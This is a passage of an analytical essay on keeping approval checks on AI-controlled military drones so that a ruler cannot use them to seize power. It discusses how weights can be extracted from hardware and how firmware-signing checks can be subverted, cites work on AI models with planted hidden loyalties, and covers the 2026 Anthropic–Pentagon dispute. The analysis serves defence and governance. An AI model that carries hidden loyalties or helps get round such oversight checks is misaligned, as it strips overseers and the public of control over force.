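A more ambitious answer is to train the model so that nobody has all of it. In the simplest arrangement that Martic and colleagues describe, one party holds the first layer of the network and another holds the rest. Neither can run the model alone, so they pass intermediate results back and forth. The protection depends on how hard it is to retrain the missing part. To test this, Martic and colleagues took trained networks, reset one layer to random values and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. Networks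 that had learned by trial and error in video games were harder to repair than networks trained on labelled pictures. The number of missing weights mattered less than their type and location. A better method than the ones they tried could make repair easier.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against a participant who leaves and rejoins under new names to collect the model's parts one after another. Neighbouring participants regularly scramble the connection between their parts with a random transformation and its inverse, as if one multiplied its outputs by 5 and the next divided its inputs by 5. The whole model works as before, but parts copied at different times don't fit together. On two language models of about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes left performance practically the same. A change every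 30 seconds slowed the models by 3% in use, and training slowed by 1.6%. To turn mismatched parts into a working model, an attacker needed at least 60% as much training text as training from scratch.

This is the best available reply to the retained-copy problem, but it assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. A ruler who seizes the data centres gets all the parts on the same day, so they fit together. A drone that flies alone also has to carry the complete model, so the participants would have to combine the parts in protected hardware at some point. A ruler may also be willing to pay for the 60%, or the full 100%.

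Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PrivDNN*, show how little data an attacker can need to retrain a small image model. They encrypted 75% of the units in the first two image-processing layers of a network that recognises traffic signs. Its accuracy was 94.3% with the key and 38.0% without it. An attacker with 1,000 labelled pictures retrained the missing part and restored accuracy to 90.4%. Training a new network on the same pictures gave 91.5%, so the attacker hardly needed the stolen one. A network that recognises ten kinds of animals and vehicles was harder to restore. Retraining raised its accuracy from 24.9% to only 58.2%, compared with 90.5% with the key. Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the original training data, since anyone with it could train a new model, but a ruler who controls the training pipeline has that data.

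Supervising the training can stop the ruler from copying a model, but the approvers would also need some control over the data and the computers to stop the ruler from training a second one.

### After the first release

Even if the training was honest and no copy exists, the weights must still be readable somewhere while the drone is using them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for AI at the scale and speed required, so the hardware must fully decrypt the weights.

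This is a serious exposure on ordinary hardware. Naskar loaded two image models and a small language model onto a Jetson AGX Xavier, a board for running AI on devices, and read the weights out of its memory. The attack recovered every byte using normal administrator rights and no software flaw. Naskar's proposed chip would block it by never putting readable weights in that memory. But the design assumes that nobody opens the chip, disturbs its power supply to cause errors or tampers with it at the factory. The state that builds the drones could try all of these, and whether tamper-proof enclosures could resist it depends on hardware rather than cryptography.

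All 20,000 drones use the same weights, so extracting them from one drone is enough. If each drone had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking them on a mission, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% after the whole fleet flew one mission and 86% after ten. In practice the risks aren't independent, because a technique that works on one drone will probably work on all of them. The ruler's engineers can also take a drone whose key was properly released and try to extract the weights in a laboratory.

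Short-lived keys help with part of this. If every drone has its own key for every mission, a key stolen from one drone won't open another, and a recorded approval won't work on a later mission. But changing the keys doesn't protect weights that somebody has already read. The state could retrain the model regularly so that stolen weights went out of date, but an old model that recognises people in a street would still be useful to a ruler for years.

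The protection is therefore strongest before the fleet is first used for real. After a long war with hundreds of releases, the ruler might no longer need the approvers if they refused the next one. They could preserve the protection a little longer by giving crews a weaker model, with a separate key, for exercises.

### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Two kinds of cryptography could in principle avoid the exposure. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Secure multi-party computation splits each number into shares held by several computers, which compute on their shares without revealing anything about the full number to any one of them.

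If the drone ran an encrypted model on its camera images, the output would also be encrypted, and a quorum of approvers would have to decrypt it. The approvers would consent to each decision instead of releasing the model for a whole mission, and they could stop approving decisions partway through. The drone would never carry a readable copy of the weights.

This protection slows the model down, and most recent work protects the input rather than the weights, which are what matter here. In the usual setting, which *Fiona* (2026) describes, a server holds the weights in readable form and a client encrypts only the input. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) are among the fastest systems. The timings below are for a language model reading a short text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and for a tiny network that recognises handwritten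 digits.

| Source | Task and hardware | What is hidden | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens on eight H100 chips | Input | 25.3 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B processes 64 tokens on two graphics chips | Input | 10.6 seconds, plus 160 gigabytes of single-use key material |
| Ren and colleagues | Digit network classifies 5,000 pictures | All weights | 5,647 seconds |
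| Ren and colleagues | The same | A few units in two layers | 190 seconds |

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 700 metres in 25 seconds, and it couldn't carry eight data-centre chips anyway.

Hiding the weights increases both computation and memory use. After the first layer, the intermediate results are encrypted too, so every later layer has to multiply one encrypted number by another. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that this kind of multiplication takes substantially more computation. In the fully encrypted digit network, the weights of a single layer took up 151 gigabytes. Ren and colleagues cut this to a few gigabytes by encrypting only the most important units, but then an attacker can retrain the missing part.

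Dividing the data requires sending a lot of it over the radio link. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Ma and colleagues needed about one second and 0.78 gigabytes of communication to process 128 tokens. A link carrying 10 megabits a second would take around ten minutes to send that much. With BERT-tiny, a far smaller model, the computation took 43 milliseconds and the data would take about 14 seconds to send. Their method also treats the weights as public by default and assumes that the two computers follow the rules and don't share what they know, which is hard to rely on when a ruler controls the drone. It needs contact throughout, so it wouldn't work for a drone under jamming.

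Encrypted computation is getting faster, however. A system by You et al. ran the language model BERT-Base on encrypted input in 24.6 seconds on one A100 chip, compared with a reported 602 seconds for an earlier system. This approach might become practical for a small targeting model on a slow vehicle, or for a fixed gun with a cable to a data centre, well before it does for a fast drone.

### Doing without the model

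All of this protects the weights, but a ruler may not need them. The drone's motors and warhead work without any AI. A soldier can fly the drone by radio while watching its camera feed, or a simple program can fly it to a set of coordinates, which is enough to attack a crowd in a known square.

Lower accuracy may not deter the ruler either. Ren and colleagues consider a network practically unusable for unauthorized users once its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for a hospital that wants a diagnosis, but a ruler who wants to frighten people off the streets could accept many more mistakes.

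Designers could also encrypt the programs that keep the drone stable in the air or the timing of its detonator, but a ruler could replace these parts, because anyone can buy flight controllers for civilian drones and a state that makes warheads can fit a plain fuse. The approvers' key matters most when the AI does something that the ruler can't easily get done another way. Coordinating thousands of drones against an army that jams their radios and shoots back is probably such a task, and a ruler without the weights might have to train a new model first. But a ruler could hold a capital city with 2,000 drones flown by human pilots, without any key.

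## The case for dividing control of weights, firmware and chips

The approvers' key protects little if a ruler's engineers can train another model, sign new firmware or order different chips. One answer is that a check holds only if no single party can build the whole weapon. Different bodies would control the weights, the firmware, the chips, the factory and the training. A ruler who wanted drones without an authorization requirement would then have to win over several of them or find substitutes for what they hold. This responds to the omission argument, whose premise is that the ruler commands design, training and production.

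For the fleet of 20,000 drones, the division could look like this:

| Part | Possible holder | What the ruler gains by capturing only this holder | How the ruler might do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A court's technical office, or several bodies with shares of a key | A readable model, but no drone in the fleet that will run it without approval | Train or obtain another model |
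| Firmware signing key | The court, the legislative committee and the inspector jointly | Updates that remove the approval step from the whole fleet | Order chips that trust a different key |
| Chip root of trust | A chip maker in another country | New chips that accept the ruler's firmware | Use ordinary chips with no such lock |
| Factory | Inspectors who report to the legislature | Time to build ungated drones unnoticed | Build in a plant that the inspectors don't know about |
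| Training | Auditors chosen by rival parties | A model with different targets | Train in another data centre |

The body that signs firmware is one of the more important holders, because a ruler who captured it alone could issue an update that makes each drone save a readable copy of the weights when the approvers release the decryption key for a genuine mission. After that mission, the ruler would have the model and a fleet that runs it without approval. The firmware-signing key therefore needs at least as much protection as the permission to fire.

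### Signing the same program

In multi-party code signing, the chip accepts new firmware only if several bodies have signed it. This uses the same cryptography as mission approval. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the master signing key of the domain name system with a quorum. Each of its two sites has seven volunteers who hold credentials, and at least three of them normally have to take part before anyone can use the key. In February 2020 a signing ceremony was delayed by several days because a safe wouldn't open.

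The signers have a harder time knowing what they are signing. They can read the source code that programmers write, but the chip runs a program that a compiler makes from it. A ministry engineer could show the court harmless source code and then ask it to sign a program compiled from a different version.

Reproducible builds close this gap. Each signer compiles the same source code on its own computer, and all of them should get identical programs. They can check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, typically 256 binary digits long. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. The court signs only if its own hash matches that of the ministry's file.

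Ordinary software often fails this test for mundane reasons, such as the compiler writing the time of day into the program or processing files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers can remove these differences, but they have to find them one at a time. For example, several developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, independently build each release and publish signed hashes of the result.

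All the signers could still be fooled together if they use a compiler that the ministry supplied. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the trick in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler can insert a back door into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without the back door appearing in any source code. David A. Wheeler later devised a test for this. The signers compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. The output should match the suspect compiler exactly.

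Matching hashes also don't show that the source code is harmless. Somebody still has to notice a line that skips approval for certain serial numbers. In 2024 the programmer Andres Freund discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool widely used on Linux, because logins were taking about half a second too long. The contributor who planted it had spent roughly two years earning the project's trust. A ruler's engineers would have that trust from the start, since writing the firmware is their job. The signers would have a better chance of catching a back door if the approval code were only a few thousand lines and ran on a separate part of the chip.

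### Auditing the training and the factory

Hashes can also show whether a model's weights have changed. Forethought recommends hashing a model immediately after training, saving the hash in several safe places and regularly checking the model against it. A drone could be built to load only models whose hashes the signers had approved, and the signers could approve a new hash when the army needed a version for the desert.

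But nobody can read a file of weights the way they read source code, so the auditors may have missed something in the model. The fingerprint shows only that the drone has the model they examined.

Auditors would like to repeat the training and compare fingerprints of the weights, but the weights usually differ even when no one has tampered with the training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer that kept only three significant digits would still have 1,000 after adding 4 to 1,000 twice, because it would round 1,004 down each time. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time.

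The auditors could insist on a fixed order, though this would slow training somewhat. They could save the model at 1,000 points during training, then repeat 20 randomly chosen stretches between those points. If the ministry's engineers had tampered with 100 stretches, the auditors would miss all of them about 12% of the time. If only one had been tampered with, they would miss it 98% of the time. Repeating a stretch reproduces any fault in the data, so the auditors would have to examine the training pictures as well. Forethought suggests giving different stages of development to different teams and having several people review all the code. It also suggests keeping separate human teams in charge of these stages even after AI could do all the work.

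Factory inspectors have an easier job, provided that they know the factory's location. If one drone in ten lacked the approval step, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such drone 99.5% of the time. Inspectors could also count chips. A plant that received 22,000 chips and delivered 20,000 drones would have to account for the difference.

### How many holders a ruler must capture

Suppose each of five approvers has an independent 0.3 probability of falling under the ruler's control, whether through bribery, threats or sympathy. The probability that at least three fall is

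10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The probability that all five fall is only 0.3⁵, or 0.002. A larger quorum is therefore safer from the ruler, but it is also more likely to fail in a real emergency. If each approver is unreachable with an independent probability of 0.1, the trade-off is:

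| Quorum | Ruler captures enough approvers | Enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| Two of five | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 59% |

The 16% that makes three of five look like a good compromise is too low if the head of government and the defence minister are plotting together. They get the third approval they need with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With a quorum of four they succeed 22% of the time, and with a quorum of five 2.7%.

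The same bodies could use a different quorum for each job. A drone under attack can't wait for an absent judge, but most firmware updates can wait a week. If all five bodies had to sign an update, they could do so on 59% of days. If their absences were also independent from one day to the next, they would fail to sign for seven days in a row only about once in 500 times. Requiring three approvals to fire and five to change the firmware would be reasonable, except when an enemy has found a flaw and the drones need a repair that night.

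All these figures assume that the five approvers act independently, which is no longer true if one ruler appoints them all. If the ruler chooses only people who are certain to obey, the probability of capture is 100% no matter how many of them must approve.

Even a small chance that one ruler appoints all the approvers greatly increases the risk of losing them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ruler gets to appoint five loyal approvers, and that otherwise each is captured independently with probability 0.22. Each approver's overall risk is still 0.3, and the risk of losing at least three is 17%, almost the same as before. But the risk of losing all five is now 10% instead of 0.2%. Increasing the quorum can't bring the risk below the chance that somebody captures all five at once. Having different bodies appoint the approvers, for terms that end in different years, can reduce that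 chance.

### Three briefcases in August 1991

The Soviet Union divided nuclear authority among its leader, its defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who each had a briefcase for sending permission to use nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the leader, had appointed the other two.

On 18 August 1991, plotters including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, cut off Gorbachev's telephones at a holiday house in Crimea. The officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase lost contact with Moscow and took it back there the next day. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, already had a briefcase. When the coup collapsed, Gorbachev briefly made him acting defence minister as well. Moiseyev may therefore have had all three briefcases at some point (Gorbachev's, the defence minister's and his own), though accounts differ on who had which and when.

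Accounts also differ on how many of the three had to agree. The briefcases may not have mattered much, because they sent permission to the General Staff, which had the launch codes. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, argued that the General Staff could have launched without the politicians. If so, the system was closer to a software check than to a weapon that needed three keys. People further down the chain of command could still refuse, and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup, but a fleet of drones has nobody in that position.

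### Several complete suppliers

Forethought also proposes a "balance of production", in which several companies supply autonomous weapons so that no company could stage a coup by subverting its own weapons. With four equal suppliers, a company that planted hidden loyalties would control 5,000 of the 20,000 drones. The AI inside the drones must also come from different developers, or one developer could subvert all four companies' drones.

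This divides the fleet among suppliers rather than dividing control of each weapon. Each supplier can make a complete drone, so none has a part that the others lack. That is sensible protection against a disloyal supplier, but it may help a disloyal ruler, who can drop any company that refuses to cooperate and order more drones from the other three.

Other proposals by Forethought are better suited to restraining a ruler. Different officers could command different groups of weapons, so a head of state would need the cooperation of several officers to use a large force. Separate companies could handle separate stages of AI production. The weapons could also have a remote off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgment, although somebody would have to decide who held it, and a ruler could leave it out of the next batch of weapons.

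### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is a recent case of a supplier trying to keep a say over military use of its product, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic refused to agree to a contract term rather than withholding a key or a chip.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance existing law didn't address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into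 every contract for AI services.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised them and would never have "any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

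Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

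Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that its terms restricted the military more than the law did. He also complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked those questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

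Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic alone would then have decided whether to grant the exception. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

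Both sides said they opposed much the same things, but they disagreed over whether a supplier could prohibit them as a condition of sale. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reported.

Anthropic had very little physical control. The limits it set were purely contractual, and once the Pentagon or a contractor had the model, the company couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic did control the next version, because it trains each new version of Claude, and new versions completely replace the old ones.

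That was enough for the D.C. Circuit to uphold the designation. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority wrote that the Pentagon couldn't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Lin's case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She ruled that the government had exceeded that law, denied Anthropic due process and unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018. It read this law as covering "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, with a test that "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion also cited the danger that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to the Reuters report in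 Defense News.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label.

The majority's reading is a problem for anyone who wants to divide control of a weapon. A company that held part of the firmware key for 20,000 drones could deny their function by refusing to sign. The safeguard is designed to give the company that power, but a defence secretary could treat it as a security risk unless Congress had passed a law requiring it.

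Other suppliers were willing to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Palantir's Maven platform now offered models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model and that the "number one idea is to get multiple models". His reason was that the leading company keeps changing, but the policy also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses.

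By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to the BBC report *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into many systems (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026), so the change took about seven months. But Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without a model during that time, because Hegseth had ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help.

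The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

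### Whether a company should have a veto

Hegseth argued publicly that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection even for people who agree with both of Anthropic's limits. A company that could stop a head of government from attacking parliament could also stop an elected government from defending the border, and voters can't dismiss the company's board. Its owners might change, or its executives might want power for themselves. Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

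The objection is much weaker against a company that only declines to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Such a refusal does little harm to an elected government, but it also does little to stop a ruler planning a coup if another supplier is willing to sell. A company that could switch off drones it had already delivered would be a real obstacle to a coup, but it would also have exactly the power Hegseth objected to.

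Forethought thinks contracts are a promising way to share power because they can give the government and the company each a veto over particularly dangerous projects. The events of 2026 suggest that such terms are hard to obtain, at least from an administration that regards them as an insult. A law passed by the legislature to name the holders of each part would be more democratic. The court and the legislative committee could then decide whether to sign new firmware, while the company maintained the equipment and carried out their decision. Voters could change that law through their representatives, but a ruler with a loyal majority could also change it, though only through a public vote.

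### Chips from abroad

A ruler can threaten a domestic company with prosecution, but has less power over one in another country. Partly for this reason, Forethought suggests supporting the chip supply chain in several countries. The industry is already spread across borders. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. A foreign chipmaker could give the drones' chips a root of trust that accepts new firmware only if it is signed abroad. The ruler would then need foreign help to remove the approval step.

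A targeting model small enough for a drone doesn't need the most advanced chips. The 2,000 chips needed for a force to hold the capital would fit in a suitcase, and a ruler could buy them years in advance or smuggle them in. Ukrainian investigators who took apart Russia's Lancet drones reported finding Nvidia Jetson boards inside, despite Western export controls. A foreign veto over chip supplies is more effective against a large data centre, which needs thousands of advanced chips and regular replacements. That veto is also less independent if the ruler is an American president, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

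A country that accepts a foreign signature gives up part of its sovereignty. A foreign government could order the chip maker to refuse an urgent repair during a war, or to demand a political concession in return. Some European politicians raised a similar worry in March 2025. After the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, they asked whether Washington could disable their F-35 fighter jets. The Pentagon denied that the F-35 had a "kill switch", but the jets do depend on American software updates and spare parts.

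Countries have occasionally accepted such a veto by treaty. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions between states. The United States and Britain agreed not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. After the war the Americans could build bombs without British help, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto.

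## The case that a removable check still slows a seizure of power

An approval rule on drones might not last, just as Britain's veto over the American atomic bomb ended after a little over four years. Some supporters accept this and still want the rule, because a ruler who needs months to get around it may be caught in that time, or may never start.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit in their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups that somebody seizing power could remove some of the protections they recommend, but they think that even small improvements would noticeably reduce the risk.

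### The cost of removing a check

A head of government who deletes the approval step from the 20,000 drones takes a veto away from the court, the legislative committee and the inspector, so all three have a reason to fight the change. Forethought argues that such a coalition might be strong enough to save a protection that the leader could in principle remove alone. A legal requirement is also harder to repeal than an organisation's internal policy, though it is harder to adopt in the first place.

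A ruler also needs an excuse to remove the check, and a check that gets in the army's way provides one. If all five approvers had to agree, absences alone would often ground the fleet, and the ruler could honestly call the rule dangerous. That complaint would be much less convincing if only three of the five had to agree. Forethought makes the same argument about AI companies, where security measures are harder to scrap if they barely slow the researchers down.

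Removing several protections is riskier for a ruler than removing one. Suppose there are five, and each removal carries an independent 10% chance that an official resigns and tells the press. The ruler then has only a 59% chance of removing all five without that happening. But a single emergency order suspending all five would carry the 10% risk only once, and Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis.

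### Rulers who act only when it is easy

Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power could be opportunists. A president who would never spend a year building a private army might still use an army of obedient drones on the night of a lost election. With an approval rule in place, that president would have to start preparing long before the election. Forethought suggests that removing easy opportunities might prevent most coup attempts, even if a determined plotter could still succeed.

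This is hard to test because a leader who decides against a coup leaves no event to count. The indirect evidence mostly fits. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, collected 83 cases since 1945 in which leaders tried to extend their terms by unconstitutional means, of which 64 succeeded. Leaders were more likely to try in presidential democracies and in regimes built around one person, where the executive already had more power. An earlier version of *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that, in ordinary coups, the expected chance of success significantly affected whether plotters tried. According to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, the strongest predictor of a coup is how much influence the armed forces already have in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable.

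Other explanations fit these findings too. Presidents often face term limits, which gives them a motive that many prime ministers lack. The 77% success rate in Zhu's cases could mean that leaders choose their moment carefully, or that people who already run a country are hard to stop.

Some leaders also try to seize power because they are cornered. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) study self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally uses force or threats against another branch of government to keep or gain power. They cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and the president can't make a deal with the legislature. They classify the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a self-coup attempt by President Trump, which went ahead without the military's support and failed.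 Poor odds may not deter a cornered leader, but a check on the drones could still help defeat the attempt.

Forethought's last reason is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. A party leader who may be in opposition in five years has reason to limit whoever commands the drones then. Davidson told AXRP that if courts, legislators and others agreed on such limits early, a head of state planning a coup would face "more of an uphill struggle".

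### Eight months or 24 days

Nobody has good numbers for any of this. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10%, and called the figure "very made up". The following calculation also uses made-up inputs, but it shows which of them matter most.

Suppose a ruler can't get approval to use the official fleet and needs 4,000 ungated drones to hold the capital. A secret production line makes 500 a month, so the job takes eight months. Each month there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers the plan, which ends it. The chance that the plan stays hidden is

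0.8^8 = 0.17

If the line makes 5,000 a month, the job takes 0.8 months, or about 24 days, and the chance is 0.8^0.8 = 0.84.

Without the approval rule, the ruler would already have 20,000 usable drones and wouldn't need a secret production line. The rule cuts the ruler's chance of getting a usable force from 100% to 17% with the slow line, and to 84% with the fast one. Even the reduction to 84% would be worthwhile if the rule had only minor drawbacks.

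Changing one assumption at a time in the slow case gives:

| Change | Months needed | Chance that the ruler gets the force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17% |
| 2,000 drones are enough | 4 | 41% |
| The ruler needs 10,000 drones | 20 | 1% |
| The line makes 5,000 a month | 0.8 | 84% |
| Monthly chance of discovery is 5% | 8 | 66% |
| Monthly chance of discovery is 40% | 8 | 2% |
| Preparation takes two extra months | 10 | 11% |
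| The ruler survives exposure half the time | 8 | 58% |

Two months of preparation make little difference to the slow plan but would cut the fast plan's chance of success from 84% to 54%. Once factories can produce quickly, most of the delay has to come from something other than manufacturing. A ruler can delete a software check in days, but if the weapon depends on a key, the ruler might have to train a new model first.

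The calculation also assumes that the 20% is known. If the monthly chance of detection is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, it still averages 20%, but the eight-month plan stays hidden 35% of the time. Most of that comes from the 5% case, in which hardly anyone is watching.

The assumption I would trust least in a real case is that a faster factory is no easier to notice.

A plant making ten times as many drones probably needs more parts, lorries and workers. If every drone carries the same small risk of exposure, the ruler's chance is 17% however fast the plant builds them. Building faster helps the ruler only if output grows faster than the number of people who might notice.

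### How often plots come to light

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies, which the center describes as thwarted. So about 24% of the known plots ended before the plotters acted.

Converting that to a monthly rate requires guessing how long the plots lasted. The rate would be about 4.5% if they lasted six months and about 13% if they lasted two. At 4.5%, the ruler's eight-month plan would have a 69% chance of staying hidden.

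The real rate could be higher or lower, because the count leaves out plots that nobody noticed and some reported plots may have been invented. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) puts "alleged" plots in a separate category and warns that authorities often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders.

A bigger problem is that most of these plots were against the ruler. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified only 31 self-coups among the 943 events in an earlier version of the Cline Center's data. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with original research and counted 147 between 1950 and 2022, but that is still a small share. Security services usually look for plots against the head of government. If the head of government is the plotter, the services may help hide the plot, and discovery depends on legislators, judges,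 journalists and staff who are willing to talk.

In its policy ideas for government AI, Forethought says that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would object if they knew, and that outsiders see little of military and intelligence work because much of it is classified and legislatures often lack access and expertise. It proposes logging governments' use of AI, automatically warning an oversight body when an AI behaves suspiciously, letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress, and adding auditors at the GAO. In the example, raising the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 20% cuts the ruler's chance of success from 66% to 17%. Halving the factory's output instead would only cut it to 44%.

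### Fast factories, few witnesses and no soldiers

A delay helps only if production is slow, outsiders can see the factory or the training run, and someone can act on what they see. Automation makes each of these conditions less likely to hold.

Robots could speed up production, and a ruler could openly build most of the capacity as civilian factories before anyone had a reason to object. Although the factories would be visible for years, inspectors would perhaps have only weeks to detect weapons production in them.

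Automation also removes witnesses. If the 20% monthly chance of discovery comes from 1,000 workers who are each equally likely to reveal the plan, cutting them to ten lowers it to about 0.2%, and even the slow eight-month plan has a 98% chance of staying hidden. Deliveries of batteries and explosives would still leave traces, but training a small targeting model might leave very few.

Acting on a discovery has usually depended on soldiers. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that 18 of 21 self-coups under dictatorships succeeded, compared with 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, and that military support separated the successes from the failures. A court ruling or an impeachment has little effect if the army sides with the president, and a president who personally controls 4,000 drones may not need the army's support.

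Civilians have sometimes undone a coup. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after widespread discontent, because the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate.

He also suggested that AI companies deposit copies of their models somewhere safe, so that auditors could test them for hidden loyalties years later with better methods. This might deter an executive who expects to live under the same laws in a few years, but it would be less of a deterrent to a ruler who expects to complete a coup within eight months.

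Keeping some human soldiers is one way to ensure there are still people who can act. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and having the human army deal with any domestic insurrection. A ruler could break that ban too, but the country would still have armed people who could refuse to cooperate.

### False confidence

An approval rule could make a coup more likely if people trusted it too much. A legislature that would otherwise have refused to buy 20,000 drones might agree because three approvers had to sign every order, and might then disband the soldiers the drones replaced.

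Suppose, again for illustration, that a ruler who tries to seize power succeeds 5% of the time against a human army, 100% of the time with drones that need no approval, and 17% of the time with drones that need it. If the legislature buys the drones only because of the approval rule, the rule raises the ruler's chance of success from 5% to 17%, but if it would have bought them anyway, the rule lowers that chance from 100% to 17%. The rule does more good than harm if there was at least a one in eight chance that the legislature would have bought the drones without it. With the fast factory, that chance has to be at least about five in six.

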